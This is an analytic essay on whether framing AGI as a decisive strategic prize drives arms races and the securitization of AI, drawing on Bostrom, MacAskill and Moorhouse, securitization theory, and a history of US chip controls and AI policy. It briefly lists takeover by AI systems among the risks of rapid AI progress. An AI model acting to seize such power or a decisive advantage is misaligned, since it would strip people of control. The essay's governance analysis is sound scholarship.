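# Does Describing AGI as a Decisive Prize Fuel Arms Races and Securitization?

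## The charge and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle AI. Some of its researchers start from a premise that makes AGI a decisive prize: AGI could soon speed up its own improvement, and whoever leads when that happens could gain lasting dominance over everyone else.

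Critics charge that describing AGI as a decisive prize does damage because it gives governments that accept the description a reason to treat AI as a matter of national security, keep the work secret and race, whether or not progress turns out to be as fast as the description implies.

### Intelligence explosion, takeoff and decisive advantage

The idea of AI that improves itself is older than the field of AI governance. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also wrote that human survival depended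 on building such a machine early, though his argument did not depend on competition with a rival state.

Researchers now use the term for rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI could improve not only its software but also the chips it runs on and the capacity to make them at scale. They think the early stages of this process are arguably visible in the work coding agents already do.

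In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, added the concepts that matter most for politics. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. People now often use the words more loosely, calling a takeoff of months fast and one of many years slow. In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. Once the system does most of the improving, that effort and skill increase with its own ability, so growth accelerates unless further improvements get harder just as quickly.

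A lead matters more when takeoff is fast. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts ten years, the rival begins when the leader is only a twentieth of the way through, and the two go through most of it at the same time. In the first case, the leader might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A fast takeoff makes such an advantage more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a rival might steal the leader's work or find countermeasures.

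### What research on this premise looks like

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is a good example of governance research that starts from these ideas. Its premise is that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

The argument rests mostly on comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of "AI researchers" the world could run grows about 25-fold a year. While AI contributes little to research, this growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

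MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, after allowing for diminishing returns. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because much research needs physical experiments that thinking can't replace. Their cautious scenario, in which training runs have stopped getting bigger, still yields a ten-million-fold increase.

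That scenario also leaves out the software feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms for making AI. Such a loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the odds of that at roughly even. So the paper's main conclusion does not depend on an explosion in Good's sense, and doubting that AI will recursively improve its own code is not enough to refute it.

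MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that problems arise because people and institutions don't speed up along with technology. They ask us to imagine the century from 1925 with the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They call the resulting problems "grand challenges" and list takeover by AI systems, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, regimes that lock in their values, the moral standing of digital minds, claims on resources in space, competitive pressure, damage to public reasoning, the sharing of enormous wealth, and problems nobody has foreseen.

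The idea of AGI as a decisive prize appears under concentration of power. A country or company at the frontier might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by securing minerals, energy sites or patents before others recognize their value. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if economies grow faster than exponentially, a small lead widens even when everyone follows the same growth path.

A made-up case shows how. Let capability double after 12 months, again after 6 more, again after 3, and so on. A rival exactly six months behind has two-thirds of the leader's capability at month 12 and half at month 18. By the middle of month 23 it has a fifth. The rival has made no mistake and has not slowed down. (Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between the two would never change.)

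None of this is advice to race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "races to the bottom" among the dangers, because the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead, and it recommends agreements made in advance and wide access to frontier AI. An earlier research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *AI Governance*, also listed a race that sacrifices safety as a risk. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also want data centers and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and they warn that explosive industrial growth could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. A defense official could read those passages as a case for developing AGI first, which is the sort of reading that worries the critics.

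### The warning of 2018

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, first stated the worry in full in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which shared the best-paper prize at that year's main conference on AI, ethics and society. They mainly distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race and examined the risks of each.

They thought the rhetoric had some basis. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and states had begun to announce large ambitions. In 2017, China's government had published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing began with that plan.

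Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh name two harms, corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. Talk alone could produce either, since a laboratory that believes a competitor is close behind has a reason to skip tests, even if the competitor is years away or doesn't exist. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that draws on their paper, concludes that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

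An actual race adds rivals who respond and the possibility that one of them wins. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed that possibility among the concerns in a 2019 talk. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, has published the slides. A win would raise the separate problem of what one party would do with the power.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what role they and their fellow researchers should play in responding to both kinds of risk, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The suggestions in the talk a year later were more concrete. They included models for a joint international project to build AGI and for an agreement to share its benefits, and the list also covered how to talk about an AGI race at all.

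The 2018 paper was about race rhetoric in general, which is broader than talk of a decisive prize. People also use "race" for contests such as competition for market share, where several firms can do well and nobody ever finishes. An essay from Australia's Lowy Institute objects to using the word for AI because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Describing AGI as a decisive prize supplies that finish line and winner. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides place the remark "Beliefs matter" next to the possibility of a different dynamic once AGI seems imminent, with no room for many winners and an unassailable lead within reach.

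Rendall and colleagues restated the worry in October 2026. They note that some writers expect the first to reach superintelligence to be able to take over the world, and add, "This very possibility risks setting off an intense security dilemma and arms race." In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond. Rendall and colleagues blame the possibility itself, while the critics of governance research blame the description of it. If the possibility alone is enough to make states race, researchers change very little by keeping quiet about it. Rendall and colleagues also describe the prize at some length themselves, to argue against racing for it.

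### The charge as a chain

Put together, the charge is a causal story with several links:

1. Researchers describe AGI as a decisive prize. Many of them do, though usually with warnings attached, and the warnings may or may not travel with the description.
2. Officials adopt the description. They might ignore it instead, or they might pick up the same idea from company executives, in which case the researchers made no difference.
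3. AI becomes a security matter. Scholars of international relations call this securitization: people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. An official can believe in an enormous prize and still leave AI to the commerce department.
4. Secrecy and racing follow. They need not. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the very assumptions that might move the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, so that a government which took them seriously would prefer an agreement.
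5. Rivals respond in kind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, contends that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A rival might also have raced anyway, or might hold back because it doubts that the prize exists.

Each link needs its own evidence. A minister's talk of winning the AI race in a speech is evidence that officials use the language, but it doesn't show where the minister got the language or that it changed any policy.

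A long sequence of steps is also less likely to be completed than any single step in it. If each of the four steps after the first had an 80% chance of following from the one before (a figure chosen only for illustration), the whole sequence would be completed about 41% of the time. But harm can occur before the last step. Secrecy, for example, can keep outside researchers from learning about accidents even if no rival ever reacts.

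The chain can also reinforce itself. A rival's response looks like proof that the race was real all along, so the next official finds the description easier to believe. A 2026 anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School attributes the power of the race framing less to its accuracy than to its tendency to fulfil itself.

### Three questions that come apart

Defenders of the research reply that decisive advantage is a real possibility, and that governments will handle it worse if they first hear of it during a crisis than if they have had time to think. Some of the best remedies, such as agreements to share power, work only if states adopt them beforehand, and nobody can argue for them without explaining what they are for.

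This reply and the charge can both be right. Whether the description is true depends on how AI develops and how long a lead lasts, but whether it causes harm depends on what people do when they hear it. A report that a bank is short of cash can start a run on the bank whether or not the report is accurate. Whether AGI really would confer lasting dominance therefore has no bearing on whether the charge against the researchers is right.

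Governments and companies compete over many technologies that no researcher has ever called decisive. Judging the harm of describing AGI as decisive therefore also requires estimating how much more secrecy and racing there is than there would have been without that description.

Even if describing AGI as a decisive prize were clearly shown to cause harm, silence might not be better. Executives, generals and presidents can talk about winning without help from governance researchers. If the researchers stopped, the debate would lose the people most likely to mention the dangers of racing along with the prize. Writers can also convey that the stakes are enormous without describing AGI as a prize that one country will win.

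## How an issue becomes a matter of national security

Governments tax, subsidize and regulate most new technologies, and people who dislike the results can argue about them in public. A few leave ordinary politics and become the responsibility of officials whose job is to protect the nation's survival. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) sets out in full the best-known account of how that happens, the theory of securitization.

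### Speaker, threat and audience

The process starts when a speaker with the authority to talk about security, usually a head of government, a minister or a general, claims that something people value faces a threat to its survival. Theorists call the threatened thing the referent object. It is most often a state, but it can also be a group's identity, an ecosystem or humanity. The speaker also says that the threat is urgent and proposes a response that breaks the normal rules.

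If an audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures such as withholding information or suspending civil liberties. If the audience rejects it, the speaker's attempt, which theorists call a securitizing move, has failed.

E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, uses France as an example of successful securitisation. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists who had attacked it for being a country of liberty. He called the destruction of the Islamic State group a necessity and announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial powers at home. Analysts who read the speech this way study how calling the attacks a war made some responses acceptable that would otherwise have been hard to defend. They don't deny that the attacks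 happened or that the group was dangerous.

Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote the argument that a government alarmed by superintelligence should prefer an agreement to a race, imagines a country building a coal plant near a border, where its pollution kills ten of the neighbor's citizens a year. Nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option, so the number of deaths does not determine which case counts as a security matter.

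The theory builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some utterances perform an action instead of describing something. A person who says "I promise" has made a promise, which is neither true nor false but can misfire if the conditions are wrong. Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007) explains that Wæver applied this idea to security. A state's representative who calls something a security issue claims a special right to do whatever is necessary to stop it. Analysts then study what the claim does rather than whether it is accurate.

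Buzan and colleagues name three conditions that help a claim succeed. It has to follow the pattern of survival and urgency, the speaker needs authority, and the threat itself must have features that make it easy to believe in. (Tanks at the border take less explaining than a slowly warming climate.)

It is often unclear who has to accept that an issue is a threat to national security before it is treated as one. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, discusses Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but got the vote he needed in Parliament. For AI, the audience that matters could be a congressional committee or a few agency heads, and most voters might never hear the argument.

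In securitization theory, governance researchers are seldom the ones who turn an issue into a security matter. E-IR counts academics and think tanks among the "functional actors", who help shape the story about a threat but cannot move an issue out of ordinary politics themselves. The charge against researchers is therefore that they supply a story that people with authority then repeat.

### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

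The early theory concentrated on states and similar groups. These easily come to see each other as threats, whereas it is hard to convince an audience of a threat to the whole world. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity.

The same description of AGI can support either a race or restraint, depending on whom officials want to protect. Suppose an official reads a forecast that superintelligence is five years away. If the official's job is to protect the nation, the obvious danger is that a rival gets there first, and the obvious remedy is to beat it. If the official is thinking about humanity, the danger is the AI itself. The rival government faces that danger too, so joint restraint becomes a form of defense.

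Futerman, relying on a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears, thinks the two versions usually compete. Sears found that great powers tend to neglect threats to humanity when the national version prevails. A government that believes its survival depends on supremacy will find it hard to accept a moratorium or a joint international project. It may also race against a competitor that doesn't exist, a danger Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw for laboratories.

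### Futerman's reading of "Situational Awareness"

Futerman's main example is "Situational Awareness", an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons. He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence in an effort he called "the Project".

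Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". In Futerman's view, none of those six uses makes humanity the thing to be protected. The closest is a line in the conclusion about a duty to the free world and all of humanity, where humanity comes second. Elsewhere Aschenbrenner writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

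Aschenbrenner's essay presents China as the threat. Futerman found that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to the risk AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, and he worries less about the explosion itself.

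Futerman calls the essay performative, in a sense close to Austin's. Aschenbrenner presents the contest and the Project as coming anyway. But a government would be unlikely to launch the Project unless it had first accepted that national survival was at stake, which the essay urges it to accept. The forecast is therefore more likely to come true if readers believe it.

Futerman also finds Aschenbrenner's reasoning circular. Aschenbrenner argues that the national-security stakes make a pause impossible, then uses that impossibility to support treating AI as a national-security matter. He offers few other arguments against pausing.

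Aschenbrenner hopes that a comfortable American lead would leave time to work on safety. Futerman doubts that a government could use its lead that way. Leaders would have to convince the country that its survival depended on staying ahead in order to build the lead, then talk the country out of that belief before they could use the lead for safety.

Futerman's evidence shows where Aschenbrenner puts the emphasis. The passages about China are stronger evidence than the word counts, since a writer who mentions humanity only once may still mean it. Neither can show that the essay changed anyone's mind. Aschenbrenner also lacked the authority that the theory requires of a speaker. Futerman concedes that he was "essentially a 23 year old with an investment firm", and expects most of the essay's effect to depend on whether people who work on AI safety endorse it.

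Sears defines failed macrosecuritization as a failure to produce a response large enough to deal with the danger, but only historical evidence can show whether talk of national security causes such failures. Futerman therefore claims too much in writing that national securitization is dangerous by definition.

### Twenty-five American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 "speech acts" from the United States: official documents, statements by scientific groups and independent experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and then interpreted the passages in context.

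One analysis of 25 texts distinguishes two ways of making AI a security issue. Threat-based texts name an enemy, stress urgency and justify measures such as secrecy. Risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm and justify precautions such as safety margins. Both differ from normal politics, where people weigh an issue against other goods and compromise. Only two of the texts treated AI as normal politics. One was a State Department statement that named no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

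Government bodies differed sharply in how they framed AI. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.7% of all codes assigned to the text and "regulation" 3.3%. The report mentions China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.6% and "regulation" 20.3%.

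Most of the scientific texts, by contrast, treated humanity as the thing in danger. For example, a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a conservative policy program, were exceptions. If the sample is at all typical, this weakens the charge against researchers, because experts mostly warn officials of a shared danger, and the talk of a national one comes largely from elsewhere.

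Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute threat-based talk to the perception of great-power rivalry and the habits of defense institutions, which put national security first. Administrative agencies discourage such talk because they turn alarming matters into routine ones and already have regulations to apply. Scientists drive the talk of danger to humanity. The party in power may also matter, since threat-based documents came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones from Joe Biden's, but the two researchers consider that evidence inconclusive.

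A commission on national security was likely to write about adversaries whatever AGI researchers had published. The contrast between the two documents may therefore show how institutions choose their words, rather than any effect of language on institutions.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe mixed consequences. Among the harms, they expect states that treat AI as a national security issue to militarize it, spend more on the race and take less care, which would make agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a state might bomb a rival's data centers to stop it from gaining an insurmountable advantage.

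But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe cases where national self-interest protects everyone. If the US government makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. A state that fears AI-designed pathogens might require safeguards that make other countries safer too. They conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a government frames the threat and what it does in response, whereas Futerman puts far more weight on the referent object.

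They also disagree about the remedy. Futerman suspects that treating the protection of humanity as a security matter would, if it succeeded, be safer in the long run than ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a risk to manage and return it to ordinary politics over time. They point out that drug and aircraft makers already have reporting duties like those in Biden's order, and that imposing them didn't require declaring an emergency. But they think a system in which governments register and control every powerful model probably would require securitization. People who want very strict limits on AI may therefore need some of the same alarm that critics fear.

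Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw these consequences from earlier literature and hypothetical cases, not from the coding. Counting codes in 25 texts could not have revealed them. Their view of Aschenbrenner is also not fully independent support for Futerman's, since they thank Futerman for comments on their drafts.

### Preparing for what everyone expects

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht uses "securitisation" for any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial circles to national-security ones. The mechanism he describes doesn't require an audience to believe in any threat. Such a shift is a matter of degree, and is easier to observe than a change in what people accept.

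When prominent people predict that the security establishment will soon take charge of AI, they can help bring that about, because others start to prepare for it. Think tanks recast their proposals in security terms, funders pay for security work, and advocates look for a defense angle on whatever they already cared about. Leicht parodies this reaction as "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Each adjustment is sensible by itself, but together they produce a policy world full of security plans and experts, and the debate moves from whether the shift is a good idea to how to carry it out.

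Leicht wrote in response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper that proposed deterring dangerous AI projects through the threat of mutual sabotage. Its three authors were Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety advocate, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had recently won a defense contract. Leicht took the paper as a sign that people had stopped asking whether AI should become a security matter, and suggested that several groups have reasons to encourage this besides honest worry:

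- Leading AI labs could gain protection from competitors. A new company would struggle to match their ties to government and their security facilities.
- Defense contractors benefit from the mere perception that the shift is under way. Once a company has a solid base of government contracts, the Pentagon's slow decision-making tends to keep it in business, and investors know this.
- Safety advocates need Republican support. Republicans have little appetite for regulating a commercial product but might agree to make a strategic capability more reliable.

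Some people may also say that the government will step in when they mean only that AI will be a very big deal. Leicht has some sympathy for them, but thinks this shorthand makes it harder to tell how fast the government is moving.

Leicht acknowledges that these are guesses about motives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that major AI companies adopted the national-security framing in their comments on the federal government's AI Action Plan, but what they wanted from it is less clear. Amazon's submission argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve national security, which is a request for the government not to interfere. A company can invoke the nation's survival to escape government control as easily as to become a protected contractor, and Leicht's account of the labs covers only the second use.

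Leicht also doubted that the shift had gone far by March 2025. Defense contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Private investors were already paying for progress, and Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the government to spend less and stay out. But Leicht thought an external shock could remove these obstacles. An assessment from early 2025 is also weak evidence about late 2026.

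The mechanism is plausible but hard to confirm. If AI moves under security control, people whose predictions helped cause the shift will look the same as people who only foresaw it. Leicht's account would gain support if the preparations came well before any new military use for AI, and official involvement then grew fastest where people had prepared most.

### How much do words matter?

A simpler explanation is that governments treat AI as a security issue because it is useful to armies and important to the economy. Officials can reach that conclusion on their own. Futerman accepts that material facts make securitization easier or harder but holds that persuasion decides whether it happens. He gives little argument for why persuasion matters more.

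The founders of securitization theory are inconsistent about what gives security language its force. Stritzel finds that in some passages the words have force of their own and can even create the speaker's authority, while in others the speaker's power comes from their position and the situation. If words have force of their own, a vivid description of AGI could turn it into a security issue almost anywhere. Stritzel favors the view that the force comes from context. On that view, the same description works only where rivalry and institutions already support it, and researchers deserve less of the blame.

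Studies of texts can't settle whether describing AGI as a decisive prize contributes to securitization. Balzacq and colleagues report that proponents of process-tracing, a method that follows the mechanisms behind a particular outcome, think analyzing language can show whether securitization happened and what form it took. But they consider process-tracing better at explaining why an attempt to securitize an issue succeeded. For AI, that would mean finding out who briefed whom before a particular export control or contract, and whether officials would have acted anyway.

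Researchers have also studied successful securitizations more than failed ones. The political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty regards American cybersecurity as a failed case. Officials issued many warnings in the 1990s and more after the attacks of September 11, 2001, yet exceptional measures remained rare. The government relied on ordinary risk management, which she attributes to the large role private companies had in protecting critical infrastructure. Private companies also build the most advanced AI, so alarming speeches about it may lead to weaker measures than the language suggests.

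Similar rhetoric can also lead to different policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) describes how practice in the United States, the European Union and China diverges even as their rhetoric converges, and attributes the difference to local institutions. Securitization theory helps explain how AI got onto the security agenda in all three places, but explains much less about what governments do with it afterwards.

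In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) tries to predict where securitization will succeed. Max distinguishes "low" AGI, meaning commercial systems for the public, from "high" AGI, meaning state systems for intelligence and war. The prediction draws on a finding from psychology that people think concretely about what is familiar and abstractly about what is distant. Engineers who work with a commercial model every day know its limits, so they resist an official who calls it a threat to civilization. An official who says the same about a rival's secret military system meets no such resistance, because hardly anyone has experience with it.

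Max expects everyday experience with commercial AI to stop protecting it from securitization if any of three things happens: AI comes closer to giving a decisive military advantage, governments move the work into classified programs, or rivalry between states makes people more willing to believe in threats. The second condition complicates the charge that describing AGI as a decisive prize fuels securitization, because that charge places secrecy after AI has become a security matter. In Max's account, secrecy helps make AI a security matter by removing the everyday experience that would contradict a frightening description.

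One of Max's examples fits the prediction poorly. Advanced chips were a commercial business whose firms dealt directly with one another when the United States restricted sales to China on security grounds in October 2022. Max attributes the success of this securitization to deliberate political decisions and the general climate of rivalry. That may well be right, but a framework that can explain both why an industry resists securitization and why that resistance fails is hard to prove wrong. Max offers no data and asks others to study which attempts succeed. A test would have to name particular commercial uses of AI and predict in advance which ones governments will leave alone.

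## How the idea of a decisive prize reached governments

In the United States, it is partly known who briefed whom, because several people moved between research groups and the White House and journalists reported on them. Influence is documented if a named person or text brought the idea to officials who then made a decision because of it. It is only plausible if officials knew the idea and acted as believers would, but also had other reasons to do so. Often the only evidence is that the idea came before the policy.

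### The commission and the chip controls

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines.

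The commissioners plainly believed in a race. But they wrote in their introduction that it was unlike the race to the moon, because AI is not a single breakthrough. A race without a single breakthrough has no moment when somebody wins for good. So the commission is good evidence that official bodies had adopted the language of a race by 2021, but not that they had adopted the idea of a decisive prize.

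Nineteen months later, on October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Transformer, relying on WIRED's reporting, traces the key work on the restrictions to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at the Future of Humanity Institute and served on Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, later advised the White House on technology.

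In a 2020 paper for CSET, Buchanan had already explained why chips are a good place to apply pressure. He described AI as the product of algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms spread through published papers and data is easy to copy, but chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

People from research groups influenced the chip controls, according to second-hand accounts, but it is less clear that the idea of a decisive prize did. The Commerce Department justified the controls by pointing to China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". His stated reason was that so many other technologies depend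 on chips, though someone who believed in decisive strategic advantage would want the same lead.

The first Trump administration had also cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, neither of which required a theory about AGI.

Transformer nevertheless attributes Biden's policy partly to a fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This explanation doesn't fit well with the dates it gives. In its account, talk of short timelines, fast takeoffs and decisive advantage became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, which came nearly eight weeks after the controls. Matheny would have known these ideas from Oxford, but he left the White House in the summer of 2022 to run RAND, a large research organization. It is therefore at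 most plausible that the idea of a decisive prize influenced the original controls.

(Transformer's account comes from the critics' side. It draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. But its main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND, so an article that traces the race to those two institutions doesn't flatter the people who pay for it.)

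### After ChatGPT

The evidence is stronger for the period after ChatGPT's release. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration grew worried about AGI and that policy came to focus on slowing China down by limiting its supply of chips. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China and that every move was meant to keep China from winning at AI. Winning at AI could mean several things, however, and the Axios passage Transformer quotes doesn't mention AGI.

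In March 2025, Buchanan, the White House's former special adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that systems deserving the name AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. He also said that leading in AI was fundamental to American security.

At least one named official came from a research group, worked on the policy and held much of the belief. But there is no known decision that would have gone differently if he had only had ordinary worries about China's army.

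Researchers and officials could also exchange ideas through other channels. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A RAND draft proposed that allied democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the necessary chips, a plan that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, publicized in a 2024 essay. The fellowship placements show access, but not what the fellows advised or whether anyone listened. The case for plausible influence is stronger here than anywhere else in the American case, but the influence is not documented.

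### "Situational Awareness" and a new Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 put dates on the scenario that researchers had described. He estimated that the size of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, so that the two combined, which he called effective compute, grew about tenfold. Four years of such growth had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size would make it plausible by 2027 that AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run enormous numbers of copies, which might produce a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

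Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to argue that superintelligence would bring military power. In that war, a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades crushed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. He reasoned that if superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of only a year or two might be just as decisive. He therefore wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply to beat China, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

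The essay was widely read. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, a few weeks before her father won the presidential election. Investors also backed its author, Aschenbrenner. His fund, which invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers, grew to more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. But neither the recommendation nor the fund's growth shows that any official changed a decision after reading the essay.

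In November 2024, an official U.S. body adopted the idea of a decisive prize almost entirely. In its top recommendation of the year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

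Aschenbrenner had drawn the same comparison with the Manhattan Project five months earlier, but the comparison was much older than his essay. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". (One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.) Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who defended the 2024 proposal in the press, also advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to armed forces. The essay came before the proposal, but that doesn't show that it influenced the commissioners. The wider talk of AGI as a prize plausibly did influence them, but that talk came from companies as well as researchers.

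The Trump administration later made its own comparison with the Manhattan Project in the November 2025 order that created the Genesis Mission. But that program uses AI to speed up scientific research through the Department of Energy and isn't a crash program to build AGI.

### Winning without AGI

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). The order gave the advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

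The plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It says the prize will go to the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", meaning the companies, chips, software and users that depend on one another. That country, it says, will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

This prize differs from the one in Aschenbrenner's essay. A country can have the largest ecosystem one year and lose that lead the next, as happens in other industries, and it can win without anyone building AGI. Most of the measures suit a contest over adoption. Those in Transformer's summary include removing regulations, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state laws and getting the government, especially the Pentagon, to buy more AI.

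Two of Trump's main advisers on AI had openly rejected the researchers' premise. Sriram Krishnan dismissed the belief that AGI was close as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who was then in charge of AI policy at the White House, wrote in August 2025 that the predictions of a rapid takeoff had failed, because the leading models were closely matched and none had pulled ahead. Sacks clearly knew the theory of decisive advantage and thought the evidence was against it. He still described AI as a race, but he defined winning as an outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

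The new definition of winning also changed the reasoning about chip exports. If the first country to reach AGI wins for good, every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival, but if the winner is the country whose technology the world uses, selling chips abroad is a way to win. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own.

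Officials under the two presidents thus reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same product, though both groups talked about a race. This is evidence against simple transmission, since officials kept talking about a race after rejecting the premise that such talk supposedly depended on. But it also suggests that the premise mattered to policy, because chip policy changed when belief in imminent AGI weakened. The comparison is confounded because the companies with the best access to the White House changed at the same time, and chip makers had obvious reasons to prefer the second view.

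### "Whoever wins AI wins"

In 2026, Trump began to sound more like he believed in a decisive prize. In early July, he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). IANS paraphrased him as saying that the leading country would gain "a decisive global advantage", but the remarks it quotes are vaguer and don't include that phrase.

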